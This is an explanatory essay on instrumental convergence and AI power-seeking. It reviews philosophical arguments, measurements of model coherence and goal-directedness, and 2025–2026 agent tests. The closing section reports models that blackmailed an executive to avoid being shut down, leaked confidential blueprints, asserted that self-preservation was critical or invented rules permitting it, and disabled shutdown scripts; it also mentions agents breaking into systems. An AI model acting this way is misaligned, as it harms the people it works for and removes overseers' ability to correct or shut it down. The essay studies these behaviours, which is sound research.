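The remaining bias is towards Sia keeping its present desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between a and b, but can first change its desires so that it will certainly choose a. Keeping its desires gives it the better of two worlds, "unchanged with a" and "unchanged with b", while changing them gives it only "changed with a". If the values Sia assigns to these three worlds come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two thirds of the time. This confirms one item on Bostrom's list, but Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources.

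An agent could favour having more choices without favouring survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death, and faces the same choice again if it lives, for a maximum of four rounds. It has five plans: stop at once, or pull the trigger up to one, two, three or four times. If it is equally likely to adopt any of them, there is an 80% chance that it starts by pulling the trigger, although an agent that plans to pull it four times has only a 48% chance of surviving.

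The three biases also give little support to the prediction that Sia would dominate or exterminate people. A world without people might be more predictable, but the outcome of trying to get rid of them would depend on their response, which is hard to foresee. People might threaten Sia's future options or try to edit Sia's desires, but a world with other agents also presents more choices, and people might help satisfy those desires. A bias can also make an option more likely than any alternative without making it likely. Someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

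### Comparing plans or kinds of plan

The most serious reply came in the comments on Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft he posted for feedback in 2023. A commenter imagined an agent with a million turns to adjust a world described by 1,000 numbers. On each turn, the agent can change a number by 0.01, or it can use one turn to improve its technology and then make changes of 0.1. The commenter argued that the question is whether the best plan probably begins with improving the technology, not whether there are even odds between one exact million-step plan and another.

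Gallow answered that two biases have opposite effects. More plans may begin by gaining power, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and he did not know which effect would be larger. The commenter then proposed a case in which the world is fully predictable and the agent has the same number of actions either way, which removes both biases, and maintained that improving technology would still be the better first step.

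Whether that is true depends on how Sia's desires for different worlds relate to one another. In a smaller example, an agent chooses between walking shoes and a bicycle, then makes one trip. With the shoes, it can end up 1 kilometre west of its starting point, back at that point, or 1 kilometre east of it. With the bicycle, it can end up 5 kilometres west, back at the starting point, or 5 kilometres east.

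If the agent's desires for the six results are independent of one another, as in Gallow's model, it chooses the bicycle half the time. If the agent instead wants to get as close as possible to a spot that is equally likely to be anywhere within 10 kilometres on either side, the bicycle is better for 70% of possible spots, the shoes are better for 25%, and the two tie for 5%. The bicycle does better more often because an agent that likes one place also likes the places near it.

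Another commenter objected to the independence assumption because worlds share features, so an agent will tend to value similar worlds similarly. This arguably makes the result a much weaker guide to real systems, which learn by treating similar cases alike. It does not fully restore Bostrom's thesis, though, because one must still specify which similarities the agent cares about. Gallow asked his critics to name a better distribution of desires. One critic who shared his conclusion thought the only non-arbitrary choice was the distribution that actual training produces, which nobody can work out by reasoning alone.

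Other philosophers dispute even the desire-preservation bias. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to pursue one of its goals. A natural reply is that the agent can fail before the change. If Omohundro's chess robot can foresee that an edit will lead to fewer wins, and can easily prevent it, then by allowing the edit the robot neglects a means to a goal it still has. The timing argument is stronger when the change is gradual or the agent does not foresee it.

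In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin raises a more basic difficulty. Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and Sharadin argues that neither of the two kinds of account he considers supports a dangerous form of convergence. Tarsney avoids this difficulty by comparing the expected utilities of an agent's options directly.

### Tarsney's partial defence

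Tarsney wrote partly in response to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad. He thinks both show that no one had yet given a satisfactory general proof that power is a convergent instrumental goal, and he tries to give one.

Tarsney's agent moves through a decision tree, making choices and meeting chance events until it reaches a final outcome. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, but doubts the arguments that any competent agent must do so. What he calls a "random agent" has utilities drawn from a distribution that favours no outcome over another, rules out no range of utilities, and gives zero probability to complete indifference. He does not assume that its utilities for different outcomes are independent.

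He distinguishes three strengths of convergence. A goal is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the option that serves it as to choose the alternative, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose that option, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Which of these applies to power depends on what it means for one position to offer a wider range of probability distributions than another.

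| Position A compared with position B | Strongest convergence towards A |
|---|---|
| A offers everything B does, and more | Strict |
| A extends B's range in every direction | Absolute |
| A would offer everything B does, and more, if some outcomes swapped labels | Weak |
| A would extend B's range in every direction after such a swap | Strict |

Money or energy comes close to the second row when it improves an agent's chances at whatever the agent attempts. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will then choose A, and will accept a small enough risk to get there.

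The third row is weaker because additional options may not be useful. Suppose B leads to three outcomes with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while A offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Compared with B, both of A's options move probability from the first outcome to the second. The agent therefore chooses A if it prefers the second outcome and B if it prefers the first, so it is equally likely to choose either.

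Gallow had warned that definitions can make the value of power trivial. If power means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is valuable in the same way as free birthday candles, and nobody expects a superintelligence to hoard candles. Tarsney accepts that his first two results are elementary but denies that they are therefore uninteresting. They imply that an agent may give something up to gain power, as well as accept it when it is free. They also cover several items on Bostrom's list. For instance, free information never narrows an agent's range, because the agent can always ignore what it learns.

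#### Options that no measure of power can rank

Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so the four comparisons may all fail to apply. Tarsney proves that no measure can always determine both which option gives more power and which option a random agent is more likely to choose.

His proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence. With four possible outcomes, it works like this:

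- (a) The agent may eliminate one outcome. Each of the other three then has a probability of 1/3.
- (b) The agent may boost one outcome. That outcome then has a probability of 1/2, and each of the others has 1/6.

An agent that assigns a utility of 0 to one outcome it dreads and 1 to the others has an expected utility of 1 from (a) and 5/6 from (b). An agent that assigns a utility of 1 to one outcome it longs for and 0 to the others has an expected utility of 1/3 from (a) and 1/2 from (b). The first agent does better with (a) because it needs protection from one outcome, while the second does better with (b) because it needs a way to reach one. For both kinds of goal, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one singled out before the draw, so ignorance about an agent's goals gives no basis for assuming that either kind is more common. Any ranking of (a) and (b) will therefore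 be wrong for some populations of random agents.

#### Near-absolute power

The difficulty shrinks when the agent has a chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. With absolute power, an agent can get what it wants whether it mainly wants to avoid one outcome or to secure one. No position is better for any expected-utility maximiser, and because expected utility changes smoothly with the available options, power that is close to absolute is nearly as attractive.

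Seeking power can still be too risky to be worthwhile. Suppose near-absolute power is worth 0.99 to an agent and a failed attempt leaves it with 0. If its present prospects are worth 0.2, it seeks power once its chance of success exceeds about 20%. If they are worth 0.9, it waits until the chance exceeds about 91%. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict much less about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful individuals cannot hope for absolute power and pursuing it is risky. This fits Carlsmith's view that an AI's motives matter more when takeover is hard.

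One agent's power, in this sense, need not reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept any topping another suggested. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the order. When people want different things and will not defer, one person's power does limit another's. But Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent gains from disempowering others.

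Gallow's model raises a worry about these results because it treats what the agent did as part of the resulting world. Suppose the budget agent cares whether it stayed under $300,000 honestly or by tricking an administrator. The honest and dishonest routes then lead to different outcomes even if the spending is identical, so neither route can offer every outcome the other does. Only the comparisons with swapped labels remain, and those never make a choice certain. Tarsney partly anticipates this. He grants that an agent averse to seeking power would rule out absolute convergence, but adds that someone who does not know the agent's goals has no reason to think it more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it. That seems fair for a random agent, but developers can try to train in an aversion, and his results do not indicate how often they would succeed.

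### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad thinks the case for existential risk requires much more than the usefulness of power. He separates three claims:

1. Goal Realization. Certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
2. Goal Pursuit. A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. They would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power in an existential catastrophe.

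Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. So the second claim does not follow from the first. The third does not follow from the second either. Most people pursue money to some extent, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. This is partly because they fear failure, but most people also find ruling the world unappealing.

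Carlsmith's framework of 2024 and 2025 contains a reply to Thorstad, though Carlsmith did not write it as one. In that framework, scruples like those in Thorstad's bank robbery example are inhibitions, and an agent with many routes to power may find one that its inhibitions do not cover. Robbing a bank is a single, plainly criminal route, so the example shows that values can block an attractive plan, but not that they would block every such plan.

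#### How misaligned is misaligned?

One informal argument for the third claim is that developers will deploy systems with goals they did not intend, and that those systems will disempower people. Thorstad objects that this argument does not distinguish small errors from large ones. A system that slightly overvalues situations in which people drink green tea is misaligned, but it is hardly a threat. The argument supports its conclusion only if the system cares far too little about human disempowerment, or cares so much about something else that the achievable gains outweigh it.

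The second possibility, which he calls "rapid swamping", can occur even if an agent cares about people. Suppose an agent values human control at 100 units and each new data centre at 1. It would leave people in control if it could build only 50 data centres, but would give up human control to build 101. An agent that gains nothing from data centres after the tenth would never make this trade. Swamping therefore depends partly on the scope of the agent's goals, and an agent with decent but finite concern for people could still be dangerous if another of its goals had no limit.

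#### Knowing and being moved

Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys came to collect keys for their own sake, and ignored chests when keys were plentiful. But he doubts that such failures will become catastrophic in systems that understand much more. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would infect people with tumours, it refused because, it said, its aim would be to save lives without creating unnecessary harm.

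This is good evidence against one kind of failure. A system that interprets instructions as people do is unlikely to misunderstand the request and give everyone cancer. But a person can know that stealing is wrong and steal anyway. An embezzler could answer an ethics questionnaire perfectly, and we would learn little from the answers about how the embezzler handles accounts when unsupervised.

Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* separates moral understanding from moral motivation. He cites evidence that existing models reproduce many human moral judgements, and argues that anyone who expects a superintelligence to lack the corresponding motivation must defend that claim. This demand on his opponents seems fair, but the GPT-4o exchange is still not evidence of motivation, since the model had no laboratory, no deadline and nothing to gain from the tumours.

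The gap may be narrower in a language model than in an embezzler, because an agent built on one often writes out its reasons before acting, and those reasons can steer what it does next. Its size depends on what agents do when a forbidden step would help them finish a task, as in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Three objections to the theorems

Thorstad's first objection to the theorems of Turner and colleagues, "premise shifting", is that they support a different claim from the one the argument needs. A result about avoiding shutdown helps to answer people who say they could switch off an AI bent on disempowering humanity, but it does not explain why an AI would have that goal. Turner and colleagues conjectured that patient agents would also gather resources at others' expense, but an agent might keep its options open by much less extreme means.

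A defender could reply that resisting shutdown is itself a way of keeping power from people, and that an agent nobody can switch off has removed one of the main safeguards. This makes the theorems relevant to risk, but refusing to stop is still far short of taking over.

#### Dreamland

The second objection starts from a small environment in the paper by Turner and colleagues. An agent can shut down or enter a room on its left or right. Shutdown is one state, and each room has three. In the right-hand room, the agent can settle permanently in either of two states. If it is patient and equally likely to value any of the lasting states most, it prefers the right-hand room to shutdown two times out of three.

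Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a network of states in which the agent can move between any two states but can never leave. Nothing happens there except harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. He requires only that Dreamland be large enough to contain a copy of each room. Three states are enough, provided the agent can also stay where it is.

| What replaces shutdown | Lasting states there | Lasting states in the right-hand room | Share of goals that favour the replacement |
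|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary shutdown) | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Small Dreamland | 3 | 2 | 3/5 |
| Large Dreamland | 98 | 2 | 98/100 |

The reasoning that led to shutdown avoidance also implies that most agents would now retire to Dreamland. If defenders of the theorem accept this, developers can easily fix the problem by offering every agent a large enough Dreamland. If defenders reply that a sophisticated agent would see the sheep-counting states as much the same, they are relying on claims about what agents value rather than on counting states. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second reply, but thinks it means giving up the argument for shutdown avoidance too.

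The second answer is better. It requires the defender to give up the claim to need no assumptions about goals, but this is a smaller concession than he suggests. As with the budget agent's three ways of being off, the count should include only differences that the agent cares about. For an agent with goals in the outside world, 98 ways of counting sheep are one outcome, while staying active leads to many. Tarsney's published account of survival compares ranges of options instead of counting states.

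#### Swapped values

The third objection is to the swapping argument. Suppose an agent assigns shutdown a value of 3 and every other outcome at most 2, so it shuts down. Most ways of reassigning these values among the outcomes would make it stay on, but Thorstad calls this "motivationally inert" because the agent acts on the values it has.

He compares it to a person who could help an old lady cross the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these actions at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four actions. Helping her has the highest value in 6 of them and a crime does in the other 18, just as shutdown was optimal for the budget agent in 6 of 24 assignments. But nobody would conclude that this person came close to committing a crime, and adding more crimes to the list would not make the person more dangerous.

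Krakovna and Kramar had offered a partial answer in 2023, since their version of the argument rearranges only values that training never tested. Someone's upbringing may teach them to help old ladies across the road but leave it quite uncertain how they would behave in a palace coup. Thorstad would reply that capable learners, like people, extend what they have learned to new cases. The dispute then depends on how well a system's values generalise, which can't be settled by the theorem or the example of the old lady.

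Thorstad's 2024 paper makes a similar point about Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, in which an agent strips resources from regions it cares little about. The theorems do not specify how much the agent cares about each region. Thorstad observes that if designers give the human region a large weight, the same mathematics implies that the agent moves resources towards people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares would presumably answer that setting this weight in a trained system is the hard part.

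### Agents with many values

Each objection fits some kinds of agent better than others. Gallow's even odds apply best to an agent for which how much it likes one world reveals nothing about how much it likes similar ones. Such an agent would hardly count as goal-directed, because steadily promoting an outcome as circumstances change requires treating similar situations alike. A more goal-directed agent is more like the traveller looking for a particular spot, who usually wants the bicycle.

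Tarsney's results depend on the agent being a maximiser. A satisficer that already has an acceptable option need not choose a more powerful position, even one that extends its range in every direction. How much an agent gains from power also depends on the scope of its goal. An agent that wants one report finished on time may already have prospects worth 0.99 out of a possible 1, so near-absolute power would add almost nothing, whereas one that wants to reshape a continent has far more to gain.

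Dreamland would appeal only to an agent that cares about its own internal states. The objection about swapped values depends more on how an agent's training extends to new situations than on how the agent chooses, so it applies to clean and messy agents alike. Cleanness matters more for the remedies. Thorstad suggests that designers could have an agent estimate the probability that people would judge an act morally non-catastrophic, and ignore any act for which that probability is too low. This filter is easiest to build into a planner with a separate step for comparing options. An agent that acts from many loosely connected habits may lack such a step, in which case some of its actions would bypass the filter.

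The bank-robbery example poses the hardest problem for the thesis because its agent has several values and power serves only some of them. Knowing that power would help with one goal is therefore not enough to predict what the agent will do. Suppose the budget agent values secret access to the purchasing system at 6 units for its effect on costs and −10 for its dishonesty. The agent would decline the access, though it would accept if it cared only about costs.

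But having many values does not by itself make an agent restrained. If the same agent has four other projects, each gaining 6 units from the access, the total benefit is 30, while honesty still counts for only 10 against it. A man who values only his many expensive hobbies has more reasons to rob a bank than a man with one hobby. Thorstad refrains from robbing the bank because some of his values concern other people and the law, and those values are strong enough to outweigh the money.

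## Measuring how coherent AI systems are, 2023–2026

Many of these arguments depend on how consistently an agent pursues its goals, and for years writers mostly assumed an answer. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein tried to check it in a 2023 essay. He noted that humans, apparently the most intelligent creatures on the planet, keep changing their goals and undermining their own plans. His "hot mess" theory holds that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. If this applies to AI, a superintelligent system is less likely to pursue a single wrong goal relentlessly and more likely to do harm through erratic mistakes.

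### Sixty entities, ranked twice

Sohl-Dickstein's evidence was a survey. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports it again alongside new experiments. Four people compiled a list of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human organisations. Five people then ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The raters did not know the hypothesis. Those ranking coherence were asked to consider how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals are, and how far it avoids undermining itself. Among living creatures, AI models and organisations alike, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

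Eleven people's opinions are weak evidence, and these raters disagreed much more about coherence than about intelligence. The ranking also partly measures how easy an entity is to describe, which favours simple things. In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique by the LessWrong writer RobertM, one reader points out that a thermostat is a more coherent agent than Google by this standard. A utility function describes a thermostat easily because the device has one target and does almost nothing, but Google is far better at getting round obstacles.

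Another commenter accepted the ranking and said that Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, because its many activities fit together less well. But Google is also far more capable now, so this kind of coherence could fall while an agent's ability to gain power rises.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, wanted a measurement that did not rely on opinion. They give a model the same question many times and divide its error into two parts:

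error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

Both totals cover every question in the set. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means none of its error is systematic.

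Suppose three models each answer a four-option question ten times, and the correct answer is A. The table uses the Brier score, one of the paper's error measures. It adds up the squared differences between the probabilities the model gives and the correct ones, so a wrong answer given with certainty scores 2.

| Ten answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
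| A 3 times, B 3 times, C twice, D twice | 1.40 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| A 9 times, B once | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The first model behaves as though it had settled on the wrong answer, while the second scatters its answers almost at random. The third is by far the best of the three but has the highest error-incoherence, because the score depends on the kind of errors a model makes, not the number.

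*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) finds that this effect is even stronger in Hägele and colleagues' main measure, which uses logarithms of probabilities instead of squares. When a model has to pick a single option and its most common pick is correct, the bias disappears and nearly all the error counts as variance. The third model would then score about 1, and so would a model that erred once in a thousand attempts. The problem is smaller in their study because questions with few errors add little to the totals, and because they asked for a probability for each option instead of a single pick for the main multiple-choice results on the leading companies' models.

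### Reasoning length, model size and difficulty

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. They used two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge). They also used 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench, where a model repairs real software and unit tests check the result, and questions about a model's attitudes to things like its own survival. They collected at least 30 samples per question, enough for the overall estimates to stabilize.

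Their most consistent finding was that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that took a model longer reasoning or more actions. They sorted questions by the model's average reasoning length or number of actions and compared groups of equal size. The pattern held for science questions, programming and the questions about attitudes. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected and switched between the two options on almost every attempt.

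The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on hard questions. RobertM points out that for Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five difficulty groups and rose only slightly in the fifth. These results give little support to a general law that more capable models are less coherent, but they also count against the view that size alone will make errors consistent.

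In a more controlled test, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks (about 47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the networks learned where the lowest point was before they learned to reach it reliably.

Averaging several attempts also makes a model more consistent. When o4-mini's answers were averaged over groups of up to 32 attempts, variance was roughly inversely proportional to group size. An agent acting in the world often cannot do this, because it cannot repeat an action such as sending an email and average the results.

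Hägele and colleagues infer from these results that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They worry more about goals that developers train in by mistake than about goals nobody trained for. Their tasks had clear correct answers, which left little room for a badly chosen reward, and they expect that the bias from such a reward could come to dominate as models improve.

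### What error-incoherence leaves out

RobertM's main objection is that error-incoherence differs from what people who worry about AI risk mean by incoherence. On this measure, a rock is perfectly coherent, as is a broken model that always gives the same answer. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost completely incoherent, although it hardly ever errs. RobertM does not find that score reassuring, because such a model could still pursue goals that conflict with people's interests.

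The version of *The Hot Mess of AI* presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, called the quantity "incoherence". In reply to RobertM, the research team agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The team also said it had not studied two other kinds of coherence: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt fit together.

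Consistency within an attempt matters more for power-seeking than consistency across attempts. Suppose a company tests its budget agent 100 times on the week of the planned shutdown. In 60 runs the agent accepts the shutdown, and in 40 it makes a plan to stay on and carries it out. If acceptance counts as 0 and resistance as 1, the error is 0.40, with 0.16 from bias and 0.24 from variance, so error-incoherence is 0.24/0.40, or 0.6. The agent looks rather inconsistent by this score, but in each of the 40 runs it stuck to its plan for as long as it needed to. A company that runs hundreds of copies would see such resistance every week.

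Variation between attempts can also be deliberate. Another commenter gave the example of games such as rock-paper-scissors, in which the best strategy is to randomise. A perfect player would make different moves in identical situations, and the measure would treat the differences as noise. A scheming model that behaves well whenever someone is testing it poses a further problem, because there are no errors to analyse.

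One reader defended the paper's relevance by arguing that a model with very general abilities and a wrong goal would fail consistently, because it would know which action served that goal and take it every time. The CoinRun agent that kept running to the end of the level failed in this consistent way. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that models do not combine strong abilities with a fixed wrong goal. The reader called this evidence "extremely weak", which seems fair. It is weakest on science questions, because a model with almost any goal has reason to answer them correctly, so its mistakes mostly reflect what it doesn't know.

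### Long reasoning or hard questions?

Models reason longer about harder questions, so the link with reasoning length might only reflect difficulty. Several readers therefore thought the result was close to obvious. Harder tasks lead to more mistakes of every kind, and nobody had a particular reason to expect models to pursue a wrong goal more consistently.

Hägele and colleagues tried to separate attempt length from question difficulty by comparing attempts at the same question. For each question, they split a model's attempts at the median length into a shorter half and a longer half. Error-incoherence was much higher in the longer halves, while average accuracy was about the same. Both halves contain the same questions, so differences in difficulty between questions cannot explain this gap.

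However, the comparison does not establish that long reasoning causes inconsistent errors. A model may reason longer on a particular attempt because it is already uncertain. Some questions may also have one wrong answer that a short argument can support and several that take a long argument to reach. Long attempts at those questions would then end in a wider range of answers, whichever model produced them.

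In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers raised the reasoning budget, a user setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. On GPQA, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself made errors less consistent, a larger budget should have increased error-incoherence. Unusually long reasoning therefore seems more likely to result from confusion than to cause it.

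The team did this work in the summer of 2025, when its models were among the best available. Companies have since released several generations of models that handle much longer tasks, so the point at which reasoning becomes erratic has probably moved. *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, from October 2026, extends the work to models fine-tuned on narrow tasks. According to its subtitle, these models contradict themselves when researchers resample their answers.

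### Scores for goal-directedness

Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to measure goal-directedness by estimating how likely it is that a policy came from optimising some reward. They generated 10,000 small decision processes, each with ten states and four actions. For half, they computed the best policy for a randomly chosen reward function, and for the other half they chose a policy at random. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. If the classifier gives a policy an 80% chance of coming from optimisation, the policy's goal-directedness is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

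The most useful clue to a policy's goal-directedness was whether it ever stayed in the same state, followed by how many other states it could reach. Policies with high goal-directedness scores stayed put less often and visited states with more exits, as the theorems of Turner and colleagues suggest they would. This directly links measured goal-directedness to something like power, but the link is modest because the comparison is between optimal and random policies, and "power" means only having more exits.

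Xu and Rivera also tried the method on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's language model. They fine-tuned one copy using feedback on every token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and another using feedback on a single random token, to imitate infrequent rewards. A classifier could use the models' internal activity to identify which kind of feedback they had received, even on a new set of mathematics problems. Xu and Rivera did not test whether either model was more inclined to seek power.

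MacDermott and colleagues, who gave a score of 0.19 to a mouse that usually headed towards the cheese, also tested their measure on a grid of 40 squares, where an agent had to reach a goal square while wind sometimes blew it towards a cliff. The agent's score fell as the researchers made more of its moves random. Its score for the official goal also fell when they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, even though it still acted optimally, because success in an easy task is weaker evidence that an agent is trying.

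The measure depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any agent that always responds in the same way gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing exactly the actions it produces, the same problem raised by Shah's twitching robot. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness by the text it writes.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" also proves a theorem that matters for distinguishing instrumental from intrinsic power-seeking. If an agent can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate result, it scores at least as high for goals about the intermediate result as for goals about the distant outcome. For example, an agent that can influence next year's project only through the money it saves this year will score at least as high for money as for the project. A high score for money therefore would not show whether the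 agent wants money for its own sake.

### Models that do less than they can

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues use this formula to allow for differences in ability:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the model's abilities − random result)

One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure it any number of times, though every reading is noisy. The researchers first ask the model only to find the height of one block, and record its error. They then simulate which blocks an agent with errors of that size would choose. If random towers average 15 centimetres, full use of the model's abilities would give 18, and the model's actual towers average 17, its score is 2/3.

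In March and April 2025 they ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task, with three, four and five blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall might have been due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then used those single measurements to build a poor pair of towers.

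The models ranked in roughly the same order on each task, and this order mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the score measures a fairly stable trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that the answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement the model fell well short of what it could do.

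Everitt and colleagues test only how hard a model works towards the goal in the prompt, so a model with a low score may still have other goals. Companies may also have trained it to finish quickly and keep its answers short, which would give it a reason to stop measuring. A model with a secret goal might score low because it saves its effort for that goal, or high because good work helps it stay in use.

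### A key with no door

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to get past this difficulty by examining the model's internals as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, navigate to a goal square on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. They let it see the whole grid because they had noticed that language models, including leading ones, wander back and forth when they can see only part of a grid. This wandering makes it hard to tell whether a model lacks ability or goal-directedness.

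The model chose fewer optimal moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model was not just favouring a particular layout. The researchers also trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map, so some apparent mistakes may have been sensible given the agent's position on it. The probes do not show whether the goal can be separated from the rest of the network.

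In another set of grids, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which now had no use, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one passed over a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs on this grid, compared with 75.5% on the same grid without a key.

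This experiment comes closest of these to separating instrumental from intrinsic power-seeking, because it tests whether the agent still pursues a useful object after its benefit is removed. But a key gives very little power, and the model may have gone towards it only because keys usually matter in games.

None of the other tests gave an agent anything to gain from power. Controlling the laboratory's computers would not help an agent build a taller tower of blocks, and a model answering a science question has no supervisor to get around. The questions about survival come closer, but they record only what a model says it would do. Agents with equally high scores could also behave very differently when offered power. Two budget agents might both use every skill they have to keep costs down, but only one of them might take access it was not given. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical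 principles require an agent to stop short of full goal-directedness, for instance by making money but not by fraud. On their scale, an agent that refuses to commit fraud could score lower than one that commits it, just as an agent that doesn't bother to measure its blocks scores lower than one that does. To distinguish restraint from laziness, a test would have to offer the agent useful access that it has been told not to use.

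## Tests and incidents involving AI agents, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026, researchers gave AI agents opportunities to blackmail a manager, leak secrets or disable a shutdown script when doing so would help with a goal. In 2026, agents also broke into real computer systems. Much of this looks like instrumental power-seeking, but there are at least three possible explanations:

- Planning that values power as a means. The agent works out that staying in operation or gaining access would help with a goal, and acts for that reason.
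- Over-persistence. The agent is trying to finish its task and treats a rule or a shutdown notice as one more obstacle. It needs no view about the usefulness of power.
- Learned habit or role-play. The agent repeats behaviour that training rewarded, or behaves as an AI would in the kind of story it seems to be in. Intrinsic power-seeking belongs here.

The first two explanations can overlap, since an agent that disables a shutdown script to finish a quiz is keeping itself running as a means to an end. But a planner that values power reasons further ahead and would also take useful access before needing it, while an over-persistent agent has no use for access once its task is over. Experiments that change only the goal, its wording or the training are the most useful for telling the explanations apart.

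### Blackmail with and without a goal conflict

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. Each model could read all the company's messages and send its own without approval. In one scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down that day and was having an affair. In another, a competitor asked the model for confidential defence blueprints.

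The researchers varied two conditions. In a goal conflict, the model's instructions told it to serve American interests while the company was adopting a more global outlook. In a replacement threat, the company was about to replace the model with a newer one. The table gives results for five of the models, with 100 runs per condition.

| Model | Blackmail, with conflict and threat | Blackmail, with threat only | Leaking blueprints, with conflict only |
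|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |

With neither a conflict nor a threat, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one run of one model leaked anything.

GPT-4.1 behaved much as a planner would, often using blackmail when its replacement would work against its goal but not when the replacement had the same priorities. Bostrom had noted that an agent has less reason to preserve itself if something with the same goal can do the work. Claude Opus 4 fits this explanation less well, because it usually resisted even a replacement that shared its priorities. In the threat-only runs, some models distrusted the company's description of the replacement, while others asserted that self-preservation was critical or invented a rule that allowed it.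 Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes. The models in the threat-only condition also had no assigned goal, so the two blackmail conditions differ in more than the replacement's priorities.

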